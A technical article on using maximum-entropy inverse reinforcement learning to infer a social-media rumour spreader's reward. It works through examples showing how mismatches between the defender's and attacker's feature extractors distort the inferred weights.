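# Feature mismatch when a defender infers an attacker's reward: how small representation errors change the result

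## What does a defender infer about an attacker, and why does it need a surrogate feature extractor?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function an agent pursues from its observed actions. Much of the work on it aims to teach machines by demonstration. For example, a program can use an expert's flights of a model helicopter to infer what the expert was trading off. In security, a defender can apply IRL to records of past attacks to infer what the attacker wanted. The attacker chose its actions using one set of measurements of the world, but the defender cannot see those measurements and has to substitute its own. The two sets will rarely agree exactly, and the mismatch may change the inferred reward a little or a lot.

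### A rumour spreader as a decision-maker

The running example is a social media platform that represents its network as a graph. The nodes are users, messages and comments, and the links show who posted, re-posted or commented on what. A graph neural network (a model that classifies each node partly from its neighbours) estimates how likely each message is to be a rumour, and the platform removes the most suspicious ones. A rumour spreader who controls some accounts can add links to the graph by re-posting messages or following other users, and a well-placed link can make a rumour look like an ordinary message to the detector.

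*Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that acts as such an attacker, and this section uses its terms. The state is the current graph. An action adds one link between an account and a message that the attacker controls. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The reward measures the attacker's progress towards its aim. In this paper, it is the fall in a score that weights each target rumour by its influence and its place in the detector's ranking. In reinforcement learning, the program is given the reward and searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. IRL reverses this problem, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as determining the reward function that best explains a set of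 observed sequences of states and actions.

### Why the defender wants a reward and not a copy

A platform that has captured some attacks could train a model to imitate them (behaviour cloning). Lyu, Li and colleagues argued against this for multi-step attacks in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media* (2024). They describe a rumour on X that three users spread in different ways. One bought followers and then posted it, a second with a large following retweeted that post, and a third with almost no followers copied the text. A model that gets one step of an attack like this slightly wrong ends up in a graph unlike any it trained on, so it has no example to follow and its errors compound.

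With an inferred reward, the platform can instead train a fresh attacker by ordinary reinforcement learning and use it to generate as many new attacks as the detector needs for training. If the reward is a weighted sum of intelligible features, the weights also help explain the attacker's motive, for example that it cares about influential accounts or about the size of a community. The reward may also still apply after the environment changes. Arora and Doshi, following an argument of Stuart Russell's, point out that even a small change can make a learned policy unusable, while the preferences behind it can carry over.

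These purposes have different requirements. To generate attacks, the defender needs a policy that behaves like the attacker's, whatever reward produced it. To explain the attacker's motive, the defender needs the reward weights themselves to be right. To predict what the attacker will do in new conditions, the defender needs the reward to be right for actions that nobody has yet observed, which is probably the hardest of the three to check.

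Another objection to inferring an attacker's reward is that standard IRL assumes the observed agent pursues its own interest without knowing that anyone will learn from its behaviour. In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues noted that a cyber attacker may act to hide its objective, and that its goal may change between the time the defender learns it and the time the defender uses it, so they model the encounter as a game. Concealment and changing goals would damage the inference even if the defender had the attacker's exact features. They are therefore separate from feature mismatch, and what follows sets them aside.

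### Maximum-entropy IRL for a single choice

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the rule used here, which textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teach. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the probability of a behaviour increases exponentially with its reward. It chooses the probability distribution that reproduces the average features of the observed behaviour without adding any other preferences.

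Ziebart and colleagues applied this to whole paths. Lyu and colleagues (2024) use a simpler version that gives future rewards no weight and treats each choice separately. Buying followers benefits the attacker only through the later post, so this version can account for the purchase only by treating it as rewarding in itself.

For a single choice the method goes as follows. A feature extractor f turns a state s and an action a into a vector of numbers f(s,a), such as the influence of the account and the number of its links. The reward is linear, r(s,a) = θᵀf(s,a), where the vector θ holds one weight per feature. The probability of an action is then proportional to the exponential of its reward:

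p(a|s) = exp(θᵀf(s,a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b exp(θᵀf(s,b))

The sum runs over every action b available in that state. Given n captured choices (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ), the defender looks for the θ that makes them most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

L(θ) = Σᵢ [ θᵀf(sᵢ,aᵢ) − log Z(sᵢ) ]

Differentiating the first term gives the features of the action the attacker took. Differentiating log Z gives the average of the features over all available actions, each weighted by its probability under the current θ. The gradient is the difference:

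∇L(θ) = Σᵢ [ f(sᵢ,aᵢ) − Σ_b p(b|sᵢ) f(sᵢ,b) ]

The gradient is the observed features minus the expected features. If the attacker's actions show more of a feature than expected, gradient ascent raises that feature's weight, and if they show less, it lowers the weight. The log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. At a maximum, the observed and expected features are equal.

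Suppose the attacker can link its rumour to a popular account (action A) or an obscure one (action B), and the only feature is influence, which is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B. In ten captured choices the attacker took A eight times, so the average observed influence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. With θ = 0, the model gives each action a probability of one half, and the expected influence is 0.65. The gradient per choice is the difference, 0.15, so θ rises until the model gives A a probability of 0.8. The odds of A are then four to one, so exp(0.5θ) = 4, and the defender concludes that this attacker values influence with a weight of θ = ln 4 / 0.5 ≈ 2.77.

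The fit represented the attacker's actions only by their feature values. It also needed the features of the actions the attacker could have taken but didn't, because they enter the expected term. A defender therefore has to describe both sets of actions correctly.

### The true extractor and its surrogate

So far the example has assumed that attacker and defender measure influence in the same way. In practice the attacker has its own feature extractor, the true extractor f′, and its true weights θ* apply to the numbers that f′ produces. Lyu and colleagues assume that the platform does not know f′, because it records each link the attacker adds but not the calculation that made the link look better than thousands of others. That calculation took place on the attacker's machine or in a person's head, so the platform has to run a surrogate extractor f over the captured attacks in place of f′.

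The attacker's features can differ from the defender's in many ways. The features that Lyu and colleagues designed for their 2022 attacker include counts of nodes and links, the proportion of rumours and comments in a community, the influence of its users, and the detector's rating of how suspicious its messages are. Another attacker might use half of these, compute influence with another formula, or use unnamed features produced by a neural network. Even if both sides use the same formula, they can get different results. In the 2024 threat model, attackers can observe only part of the network, so their average over the visible accounts may differ from the platform's average over all accounts.

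Any difference between f and f′ is a feature mismatch. When f and f′ have the same dimensions, the error is e = f − f′.

Surrogate feature extractors are also used outside security, and using one does not by itself make the inference useless. Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns, without knowing which quantities the drivers actually considered. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route shared about 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. This result supports the model's predictions, but it does not show whether the weight the model learned for left turns matched the drivers' own.

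### Features chosen by hand: the preferences of cyber adversaries

A study of computer intrusions shows how much can depend on the defender's choice of features. In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) wanted a behavioural signature that would persist when an attacker changed tools. They used system logs of six simulated attacks, recorded in exercises run by the US defence research agency DARPA, to build graphs showing which processes had accessed which files or network connections. They then matched pieces of these graphs to templates for eight attacker actions, including gaining access, downloading a tool, raising privileges and deleting evidence. This turned each log into a sequence of states and actions that they could analyse with IRL.

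The paper uses six hand-picked reward features: discoverability, attributability, sophistication, impact, evasion and duration. A table ties each one to particular states and actions. For example, downloading a tool while active on the machine counts towards discoverability, and breaking in directly with full administrator rights counts towards sophistication.

Two IRL methods then ranked the six weights similarly, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.94 across the attacks, although the lowest was not statistically significant. This agreement suggests that the fitting is reliable, but it cannot test the features, because both methods used the same ones and the ground truth for the comparison consists of the same six labels, attached to each attack's storyline.

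Some of the inferred preferences look odd as motives. One attacker downloaded several payloads and promptly deleted most of them, and the inferred weights show a preference for both discoverability and evasion. A more natural reading is that the attacker wanted the payloads and accepted the risk, but none of the six features represents that. Duration received a low weight in every attack, including one of more than 50 actions. Shinde and Doshi attribute this to the absence of data theft or similar actions that require a long stay. The weights may well work as signatures, since a signature only has to be consistent. Treating them as the attacker's own preferences requires assuming that f is close to f′, which the logs cannot establish. Shinde and Doshi leave it to future work to predict from the weights how the same adversary would attack other systems.

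### Three sensitivities

When Lyu and colleagues introduce the surrogate in their 2024 paper, they warn that "minor discrepancies could lead to significantly different attack rewards". This could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

*Reward sensitivity* is how much the attacker's true reward changes between two actions whose features are nearly the same. It depends on the detector and the network, and would exist even if nobody were inferring the reward. The 2024 paper supports its warning partly by citing the 2022 paper, where Lyu and colleagues make a claim about reward sensitivity, that two similar actions in the same state can bring very different returns because graph neural networks react to slight perturbations. For example, two accounts may be equally influential, but if one is next to another of the attacker's rumours, linking to it would make that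 rumour more suspicious. If the true reward is linear in the features, this effect is limited. Two actions whose features differ by a vector Δ differ in reward by θ*ᵀΔ, which cannot exceed the length of θ* times the length of Δ. A very steep reward therefore means that either the weights are large or the reward is not linear in those features.

*Weight sensitivity* is how far the defender's fitted weights move when f differs slightly from f′. In the two-action example, suppose the defender reads the obscure account's influence as 0.5 when the attacker's figure was 0.4. The gap between the actions shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, and the fitted weight becomes ln 4 / 0.4 ≈ 3.47, which is 25 per cent too high. The error would also be 25 per cent for an attacker who took A only six times in ten, although that attacker's reward is much flatter. So evidence that rewards are steep does not show that inferred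 weights are fragile. The 2024 paper's argument leaves this gap, which its experiment would have to fill.

*Policy sensitivity* is how much a policy changes when the reward behind it is wrong. With the weight of 3.47 and the misread influence, the model still predicts that the attacker takes A 80 per cent of the time, because the weight was fitted to match that rate. The error appears only when the defender applies the weight to a new pair of accounts. If it correctly measures the gap between them as 0.5, it predicts 85 per cent when the attacker's true rate is 80. An attacker that always took the better action would choose A under either weight, so the error would never show. Arora and Doshi warn of the opposite case, in which two reward functions differ at only a few states and actions but lead to considerably different behaviour.

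## Which differences between feature extractors matter, and which are harmless?

In the last example, the defender misread the influence of one account, and its fitted weight came out 25 per cent too high. Suppose instead that the defender's formula makes every account's influence 20 per cent lower than the attacker's figure. The fitted weight is again 25 per cent too high, but the defender also reads the next pair of accounts as 0.4 apart instead of 0.5. The two errors cancel, so the defender correctly predicts that the attacker takes the better account 80 per cent of the time. The fit can undo the difference because a single rule converts the attacker's features into the defender's.

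We should therefore sort mismatches by how they affect the inferred reward. A mismatch is harmless if the defender's features carry the same information in another form. It is lossy if they leave out something the attacker used, and distorted if f has the same dimensions as f′ but some of its values are slightly wrong.

### Harmless: the same information in another form

Suppose the defender's features are a fixed linear mixture of the attacker's, f = Af′, where A is a square matrix with an inverse. Then

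θ*ᵀf′ = θ*ᵀA⁻¹f
= (A⁻ᵀθ*)ᵀf

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. With the weights A⁻ᵀθ*, the defender reproduces every reward exactly. The choice probabilities depend on the weights only through the rewards, so the captured attacks are as probable under these weights as under θ* on f′.

For example, an attacker scores an account by its original posts and its re-posts, with weights of 2 and 1. The platform records re-posts and total posts (originals plus re-posts). An account with three original posts and one re-post is worth 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 to the attacker. The platform infers weights of 2 on total posts and −1 on re-posts, which give the account the same value, 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7.

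The rewards agree, but the weight on re-posts has changed sign. An analyst who read the negative weight as a motive would wrongly conclude that the attacker avoids accounts that re-post. The −1 means that, for a given total, the attacker prefers an original post to a re-post. So this mismatch is harmless for predicting and generating attacks, but it is harmless for explaining them only if the analyst takes the other features into account.

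Adding a constant to a feature also does no harm if the constant is the same for every action in a state. Suppose the attacker's two features are an account's influence and the number of rumours in the network after the action. If the platform knows of 40 rumours that the attacker cannot see, its value for the second feature is 40 higher for every action. This multiplies exp(θᵀf) by the same factor for every action, and the factor cancels when the model divides by Z(s). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves the general identity behind this cancellation. It also proves that maximum-entropy IRL is the same model as one econometricians use to infer preferences from choices, where only differences in utility between the options matter.

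The constant can differ from state to state only because Lyu and colleagues give future rewards no weight. If the attacker looks ahead, a bonus attached to every action in one state makes that state worth reaching. For example, if the platform's features add such a bonus to all states in which the attacker has already bought followers, a forward-looking model would partly explain the purchase by the bonus. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a state-dependent shift that does cancel, which adds an amount c(s) to the reward in each state and subtracts the discounted average of c in the next state.

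The relation also has to be linear, with the same matrix A in every state. Suppose the attacker's reward is proportional to an account's number of followers, and the platform records the logarithm of that number. The logarithm loses no information, because the platform could convert it back. But going from 10,000 followers to 100,000 adds ten times as much reward as going from 1,000 to 10,000, while the logarithm rises by the same amount in both cases. No single weight on the logarithm can reproduce that reward, so the mismatch is a distortion.

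### Why regularisation and margins break the invariance

The two-line argument assumes that the defender only maximises the likelihood. A defender with few captured attacks will often add a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to avoid fitting noise in the data. This penalty depends on the weights themselves, which change with the units.

If the defender subtracts 0.025θ² per choice from the log-likelihood for the attacker who chose the more influential account eight times in ten, the fitted prediction depends on the units of influence. If influence runs from 0 to 1, the penalty at the unpenalised weight of 2.77 is 0.19 per choice, and the fit shrinks the weight until the predicted chance of choosing the more influential account is only 66 per cent. If the platform records influence as a percentage, the equivalent weight is 0.0277, the penalty is negligible and the prediction stays at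 80 per cent. In general, only a matrix A that preserves lengths, such as a rotation, leaves a penalty of this kind unchanged.

Margin-based methods have the same weakness. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 apprenticeship learning algorithm looks for a policy whose average features are close to the expert's, without trying to recover the true weights. One version repeatedly picks weights of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that the guarantee holds because two policies whose average features are within a distance ε of each other differ in reward by at most ε, for any true weights of length at most 1. Both the distance and the length depend on the units of the features.

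Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, used a two-feature example to show how much a difference in feature scaling can reduce the learned policy's reward. The learned policy matches the expert on the second feature and falls short by ε on the first. If the true features are the learner's multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂, and both have equal weight, the policy earns a fraction 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/φ) of the expert's reward, where φ is the expert's average on the second feature. With ε = 0.01, φ = 1 and equal scales, that is 99 per cent. If the true scale of the first feature is a thousand times larger relative to the second, the fraction is −9, even though the match is still close when measured in the learner's features.

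They also tested the effect on a 10 × 10 grid, with a reward built from five random features and ten recorded paths of 100 steps each. The error is the average squared difference between the learned action probabilities and the expert's. Three of the four methods adjust the reward to reduce this error directly. "Plain gradient" takes ordinary gradient steps, RPROP adapts the size of each step, and "natural gradient" measures its steps by how much they change the policy, so the units of the features don't affect them. The fourth is Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method.

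| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true features | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| An invertible linear mixture of them | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| The true features plus random noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The linear mixture loses no information, and natural gradient and RPROP did no worse with it. The maximum-margin method's error rose by half, but that rise is smaller than the error's spread on the true features (a deviation of 0.148). Stronger evidence that the mixture hurts this method comes from separate learning curves, averaged over 25 random mixtures, on which Neu and Szepesvári report that the method "suffers badly".

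The plain gradient's error rose more than twentyfold, even though its best attainable answer had not changed. The mixture slowed its convergence, but it eventually reached good solutions. A defender who stops gradient ascent early can therefore infer a reward that depends on the units, even without a penalty. This also applies to Lyu and colleagues' method, because it fits the weights by gradient ascent.

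### Lossy: the attacker used something the defender cannot see

A surrogate extractor loses information when it omits a feature that the attacker used, or when it gives the same features to two actions that the attacker told apart. The model then rates those two actions equally, whatever the weights.

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B has the higher reward and that the doctors make a mistake 25 per cent of the time. In the maximum-entropy model, B's advantage is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Adding a million records with the same three-to-one split would only make that estimate more precise. Benac and colleagues say that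 the missing observations generally can't be recovered, and instead estimate how much must be missing.

If the omitted feature is correlated with one that the defender records, the defender attributes the omitted feature's weight to the recorded one. Suppose an attacker cares only about how many comments an account attracts, with a weight of 2 per hundred comments, but the platform records only followers. In the captured attacks, every account had 50 comments for each thousand followers, so the platform fits a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1 per thousand followers, and its predictions on those accounts are perfect.

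Now the attacker must choose between an account with 4,000 bought followers and no comments, and an account with 2,000 real followers and 100 comments. The platform infers rewards of 4 and 2, so it predicts that the attacker will pick the account with bought followers 88 per cent of the time. The true rewards are 0 and 2, so the attacker actually picks that account 12 per cent of the time. More data from the old accounts would not have helped, because every one of them fits both explanations. Econometricians call this problem omitted-variable bias, and Benac and colleagues place their work in that tradition.

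An omitted feature can bias the weights even if it is uncorrelated with every recorded feature. Suppose account A has one more unit of influence than account B, and the attacker's weight on influence is 2. A hidden feature adds 2 to A's reward in half of the cases and to B's in the other half. The attacker then chooses A 98 per cent of the time in the first half and 50 per cent in the second, or 74 per cent overall. The defender fits a weight of ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05, about half the true value, because the hidden feature's effect looks like randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an expert who acts more randomly than the learner assumes is equivalent to one whose whole reward is scaled down. The defender cannot tell from these records alone whether the attacker cares less about influence, acts more randomly or uses an unrecorded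 feature.

Coarse features cause the same loss even when no named quantity is omitted. The features in Shinde and Doshi's general model take only the values 0 and 1, so six of them can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 kinds of state-action pair. Two downloads in the same state count as equally discoverable, even if one is far more likely to trigger an alarm.

However, leaving out a feature that the attacker ignores does no harm. The effect of a lossy mismatch depends on how much of the attacker's reward comes from information that the defender's features leave out.

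### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) makes this measurable. In the paper, a teacher demonstrates a task to a learner who observes different features. The teacher's features are f′ and its reward is θ*ᵀf′, where θ* has length 1. The learner observes f = Af′, as before, but the matrix A, called the learner's "worldview", may now have fewer rows than columns, in which case it merges or drops some of the teacher's features.

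Some changes in f′ make no difference to what the learner sees. These are the vectors v with Av = 0, which together form the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the largest reward that a change of length at most 1 can bring without the learner noticing it:

ρ(A; θ*) = max θ*ᵀv, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The risk equals the length of the part of θ* that lies in the kernel of A, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the teacher's weights θ* are (0.8, 0.6) and the learner sees only the first feature, the risk is 0.6. If A has an inverse, the kernel contains only zero, so the risk is 0 and the mismatch is harmless.

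The performance bound compares the teacher's policy π_T with the learner's policy π_L. It uses μ(π), the total of each true feature that a policy π collects on average, with later steps discounted. Suppose the learner has imitated the teacher to within ε as far as it can see, so that ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε. Then

|θ*ᵀ(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; θ*) · diam μ(Π)

The left side is the gap in true reward between the two policies. On the right, σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction perpendicular to the kernel. When σ(A) is small, an imitation error that is small in the learner's features may be large in the true features. diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and it limits the error that the learner cannot detect.

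The proof divides the difference between the two policies into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length at most ε/σ(A). Since θ* has length 1, the visible part contributes at most that much reward. The invisible part can be as long as diam μ(Π), but only the fraction ρ of θ* affects its reward.

In a row of five cells, the rewards from left to right are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the two worst cells, but visits the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches what it observes may learn either policy. Because the middle cell has zero reward, all of θ* lies in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1.

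Haug and colleagues also proved that, whenever the risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. This is an idealisation, because with finitely many states and actions the set has corners, and a policy at a corner can stay optimal under a range of rewards. They also showed that when the risk is small, the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express.

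Haug and colleagues ran their experiments on a 20 × 20 grid divided into blocks of 2 × 2 squares, with one feature for each of the 100 blocks and random reward weights. The learner saw between 1 and 100 random mixtures of these features. They drew five worldviews for each number of mixtures, for a total of 500 runs per setting. The learner then imitated an optimal teacher using a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, where a higher factor gives later rewards more weight.

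In all three settings, the learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But learners with a fairly high risk often did well, so the bound was much more pessimistic than the typical result. Performance also suffered less at the higher discount factors. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient learner needs to know of only one good region, even a distant one, while an impatient learner has to recognise the good squares nearby.

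The teacher in this setting can also reveal features. In one test, the teacher chose the feature that would reduce the risk most on a 10 × 10 grid divided into 25 blocks, of which two had high reward and two were obstacles. In most of 100 runs, it started with one of those four blocks. In another 100 runs on 20 × 20 grids, with 70 features available to teach, this rule did clearly better than choosing features at random and slightly worse than a much slower rule that simulated the learner's next round for every candidate.

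These experiments support using teaching risk to identify possible failures more than to predict actual ones. They also use small grids whose features never overlap and a learner whose features are an exact linear function of the teacher's, and neither condition holds for social graphs.

### When the demonstrator is an attacker

Teachers and learners want the same outcome. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) contrasts this cooperative case, where learner and expert share a reward, with a fully competitive one, where the learner's reward is the negative of the expert's. A platform and a rumour spreader are close to the competitive case, so teaching risk loses most of its usefulness there.

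The defender cannot calculate the risk. One of the reviews that NIPS (2018) published alongside the paper asked how anyone could compute it in practice, since it requires the true weights and IRL exists because those are unknown. In Haug and colleagues' setting, the teacher computes the risk and knows both the true weights, θ*, and A. A defender knows neither θ*, which it is trying to infer, nor A, which describes how its own features relate to the attacker's.

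The defender also can't just assume the worst case. If A loses even one direction, the attacker's weights might lie entirely along it, and the risk would be 1. The bound would then exceed diam μ(Π), and since no gap in reward can be larger than that anyway, the bound would rule nothing out. The bound is therefore informative only if the defender has some outside knowledge of what attackers care about.

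An attacker's demonstrations also differ from a teacher's. In the five-cell example, a teacher who knows the learner's blind spot can do better by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells. The mirror image of that policy alternates between the second and third, so the learner's worst outcome is much milder. An attacker has no reason to give up reward to be understood, so it demonstrates the policy that is best for itself, which in this example has the most damaging mirror image. It will not reveal features either, so the defender has to find any missing ones by itself.

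The bound covers only the gap in reward between the simulated and real attackers, and a small gap isn't enough for a defender. If the simulated attacker earns less than the real one, the platform trains its detector on attacks that are too weak. But even if they earn the same reward, the two attackers could lower a rumour's suspicion score by the same amount through different accounts, and a detector trained on one attack may still miss the other.

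### Distorted: the right features with slightly wrong values

In the remaining case, the defender has the right list of features but gets some of their values wrong. Suppose the attacker rates one account at 0.9 for influence and 0.5 for activity, and another at 0.4 and 0.3. The defender, a platform that averages over more of the network, computes 0.9 and 0.6 for the first account and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second. Across many accounts, the errors follow no fixed linear rule, so changing the weights cannot undo them. The teaching risk does not describe this problem either, because no feature is missing.

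In the last row of their results, Neu and Szepesvári tested an extreme case by adding random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum value. The natural-gradient error about tripled but stayed small, while the maximum-margin error rose fivefold to 0.25 and the plain-gradient error rose from 0.001 to 0.14. The maximum-margin and plain-gradient errors varied widely between runs. The choice of fitting method evidently matters, but these are errors in the policy, and the inferred weights may have changed much more or much less. How much a small distortion changes the weights depends on how the features vary together across the actions available to the attacker.

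## Why can a small feature error produce a large error in the inferred reward?

Maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights that best reproduce the attacker's choices, so when a defender misreads some feature values, the weights have to compensate for the error. If the available actions hardly differ in some combination of features, the weights have to change a lot to compensate for even a small error.

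### How the fit absorbs a feature error

The derivation below does not come from a published source, though each step is standard. It covers a single state and assumes that the defender has captured enough choices to know the attacker's choice probabilities exactly. Any error in the weights then comes from the features, not sampling noise.

The attacker's reward for an action is θ*ᵀf′. Since e = f − f′, we can rewrite it using the defender's features:

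θ*ᵀf′ = θ*ᵀf − θ*ᵀe

The last term contains the action's reward error, θ*ᵀe, which is how much the defender would overvalue the action if it applied the attacker's true weights to its own features.

In the maximum-entropy model, the difference between two actions' rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities (the log-odds). The attacker's log-odds depend on both terms above, but the defender's model has no term for the reward error. The fit therefore moves the weights from θ* to θ* + δ, so that δᵀf comes as close as possible to −θ*ᵀe.

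We can find δ from the condition that the observed and expected features are equal at the maximum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the whole method from this condition. There, the reward weights are the multipliers that enforce the condition, so a large weight can simply mean that a feature's average was hard to match.

If the reward error is small, it changes the attacker's average features by about −Cov(f, θ*ᵀe), compared with an attacker whose reward was exactly θ*ᵀf. Changing the weights by δ changes the model's average features by about Σδ. The two changes have to be equal:

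Σδ = −Cov(f, θ*ᵀe)
δ = −Σ⁻¹ Cov(f, θ*ᵀe)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the surrogate features across the available actions, with each action weighted by its probability, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. Cov(f, θ*ᵀe) is a vector containing each feature's covariance with the reward error under the same weighting. If there are several states, the defender averages Σ and Cov(f, θ*ᵀe) over them.

This δ solves a weighted least-squares problem. It minimises the variance of θ*ᵀe + δᵀf, so the fit in effect regresses −θ*ᵀe on the surrogate features. The variance this regression explains, δᵀΣδ, cannot exceed the total variance, Var(θ*ᵀe).

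Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary least. Then δᵀΣδ is at least λ_min‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖δ‖ ≤ √(Var(θ*ᵀe) / λ_min)

Small feature errors keep the numerator small, but the denominator can be even smaller. The fitting problem is then ill-conditioned, meaning small errors in its inputs can cause large errors in its solution.

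Σ also measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this curvature as the information that demonstrations carry about the reward. Along a direction with little curvature, very different weights fit the attacks almost equally well, so a small disturbance can move the maximum a long way.

The formula for δ does not include the number of captured attacks, so capturing more will not remove the error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a similar result for rewards inferred from comparisons between pairs of recorded behaviours. Its preference model is the two-action case of the model used here. The learner cannot see the true state and estimates it with an imperfect model, which makes its features slightly wrong.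 More comparisons shrink the sampling term in the bound on the weight error, but they do not directly reduce the mismatch and regularisation terms.

Mistakes about how behaviour follows from reward can cause similar errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild mistakes of this kind can cause very large reward errors. However, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, bound the reward error under a curvature condition that resembles a lower limit on λ_min.

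### A worked example

Suppose an attacker spreading a rumour chooses which of three accounts to link to, and values an account's influence and activity equally, so θ* = (1, 1). The features (influence, activity) are (0, 0) for the reference account, (1, 1) for account P and (1, 1.1) for account Q. Their rewards are 0, 2 and 2.1, and the attacker chooses them about 6.0, 44.6 and 49.3 per cent of the time.

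The platform reads everything correctly except Q's activity, which it records as 1.05 instead of 1.1. To reproduce the choices, its weights must give P a reward of 2 and Q a reward of 2.1, relative to the reference account:

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2
θ₁ + 1.05θ₂ = 2.1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.05θ₂ = 0.1, so θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ = 0. The platform concludes that the attacker does not care about influence.

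The attacker chooses Q slightly more often than P because Q is 0.1 more active. The platform measures only half of that gap, so it must double the weight on activity to explain the same preference. But P's reward is still 2, and the doubled weight on activity accounts for all of it, so the inferred weight on influence is zero.

If the platform reads Q's activity as 0.99, the second equation becomes θ₁ + 0.99θ₂ = 2.1 and the fitted weights are (12, −10). Q now looks less active than P, yet the attacker prefers it, so the platform infers that the attacker strongly dislikes activity. It then needs a large weight on influence to explain why the attacker chooses either account over the reference.

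The length of δ is close to its upper bound in both cases. In the first, the reward error is −0.05 for Q and zero for the other accounts, so its variance is 0.05² × 0.493 × 0.507 ≈ 0.000625. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is about 0.000285. The bound is therefore 1.48, and the actual length is √2 ≈ 1.41. In the second case, the bound is 16.0 and the actual length is 15.6.

The table gives the fitted weights for several readings of Q's activity and the rewards these weights assign to two accounts the attacker has not yet had the chance to choose. One account has features (2, 0), so it is influential but inactive, and the other has features (0, 1.5).

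| Platform's reading of 1.1 | Fitted weights | Reward of (2, 0) | Reward of (0, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | (1.33, 0.67) | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 (correct) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.05 | (0, 2) | 0 | 3 |
| 1.01 | (−8, 10) | −16 | 15 |
| 0.99 | (12, −10) | 24 | −15 |

If the platform reads exactly 1.00, P and Q look identical. The captured choices then determine only the sum of the two weights, about 2.05, and more attacks on these accounts, however many, could not determine each weight separately.

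### Why a good fit does not reveal the error

The weights in every row of the table reproduce the attacker's choices perfectly. The weights (0, 2) and (12, −10) both predict shares of 6.0, 44.6 and 49.3 per cent, as do the true weights, so all of them give the captured attacks the same likelihood. Testing on new choices among the same three accounts would not distinguish the weights either, as long as the platform kept misreading Q's activity in the same way.

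The fit is perfect partly because two weights are enough to reproduce two log-odds. With more actions than weights, the fit usually leaves some of the reward error unexplained, and a defender could in principle notice it. But the unexplained part can't have more variance than the reward error itself. At the variance of 0.000625 calculated above, the misfit would lower the log-likelihood by at most about 0.0003 per choice. The platform would need more than 6,000 captured choices to expect a misfit of this size to be statistically significant.

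The norm theorists use to measure weight errors can also hide the problem. Zolnouri and Cayci state their bound in a norm weighted by Σ, the covariance of the learner's own features. This norm, √(δᵀΣδ) for a weight error δ, counts an error only to the extent that it affects rewards in the data. It gives an error of 0.025 for the weights (0, 2) and 0.055 for (12, −10), while the ordinary lengths of these errors are 1.41 and 15.6.

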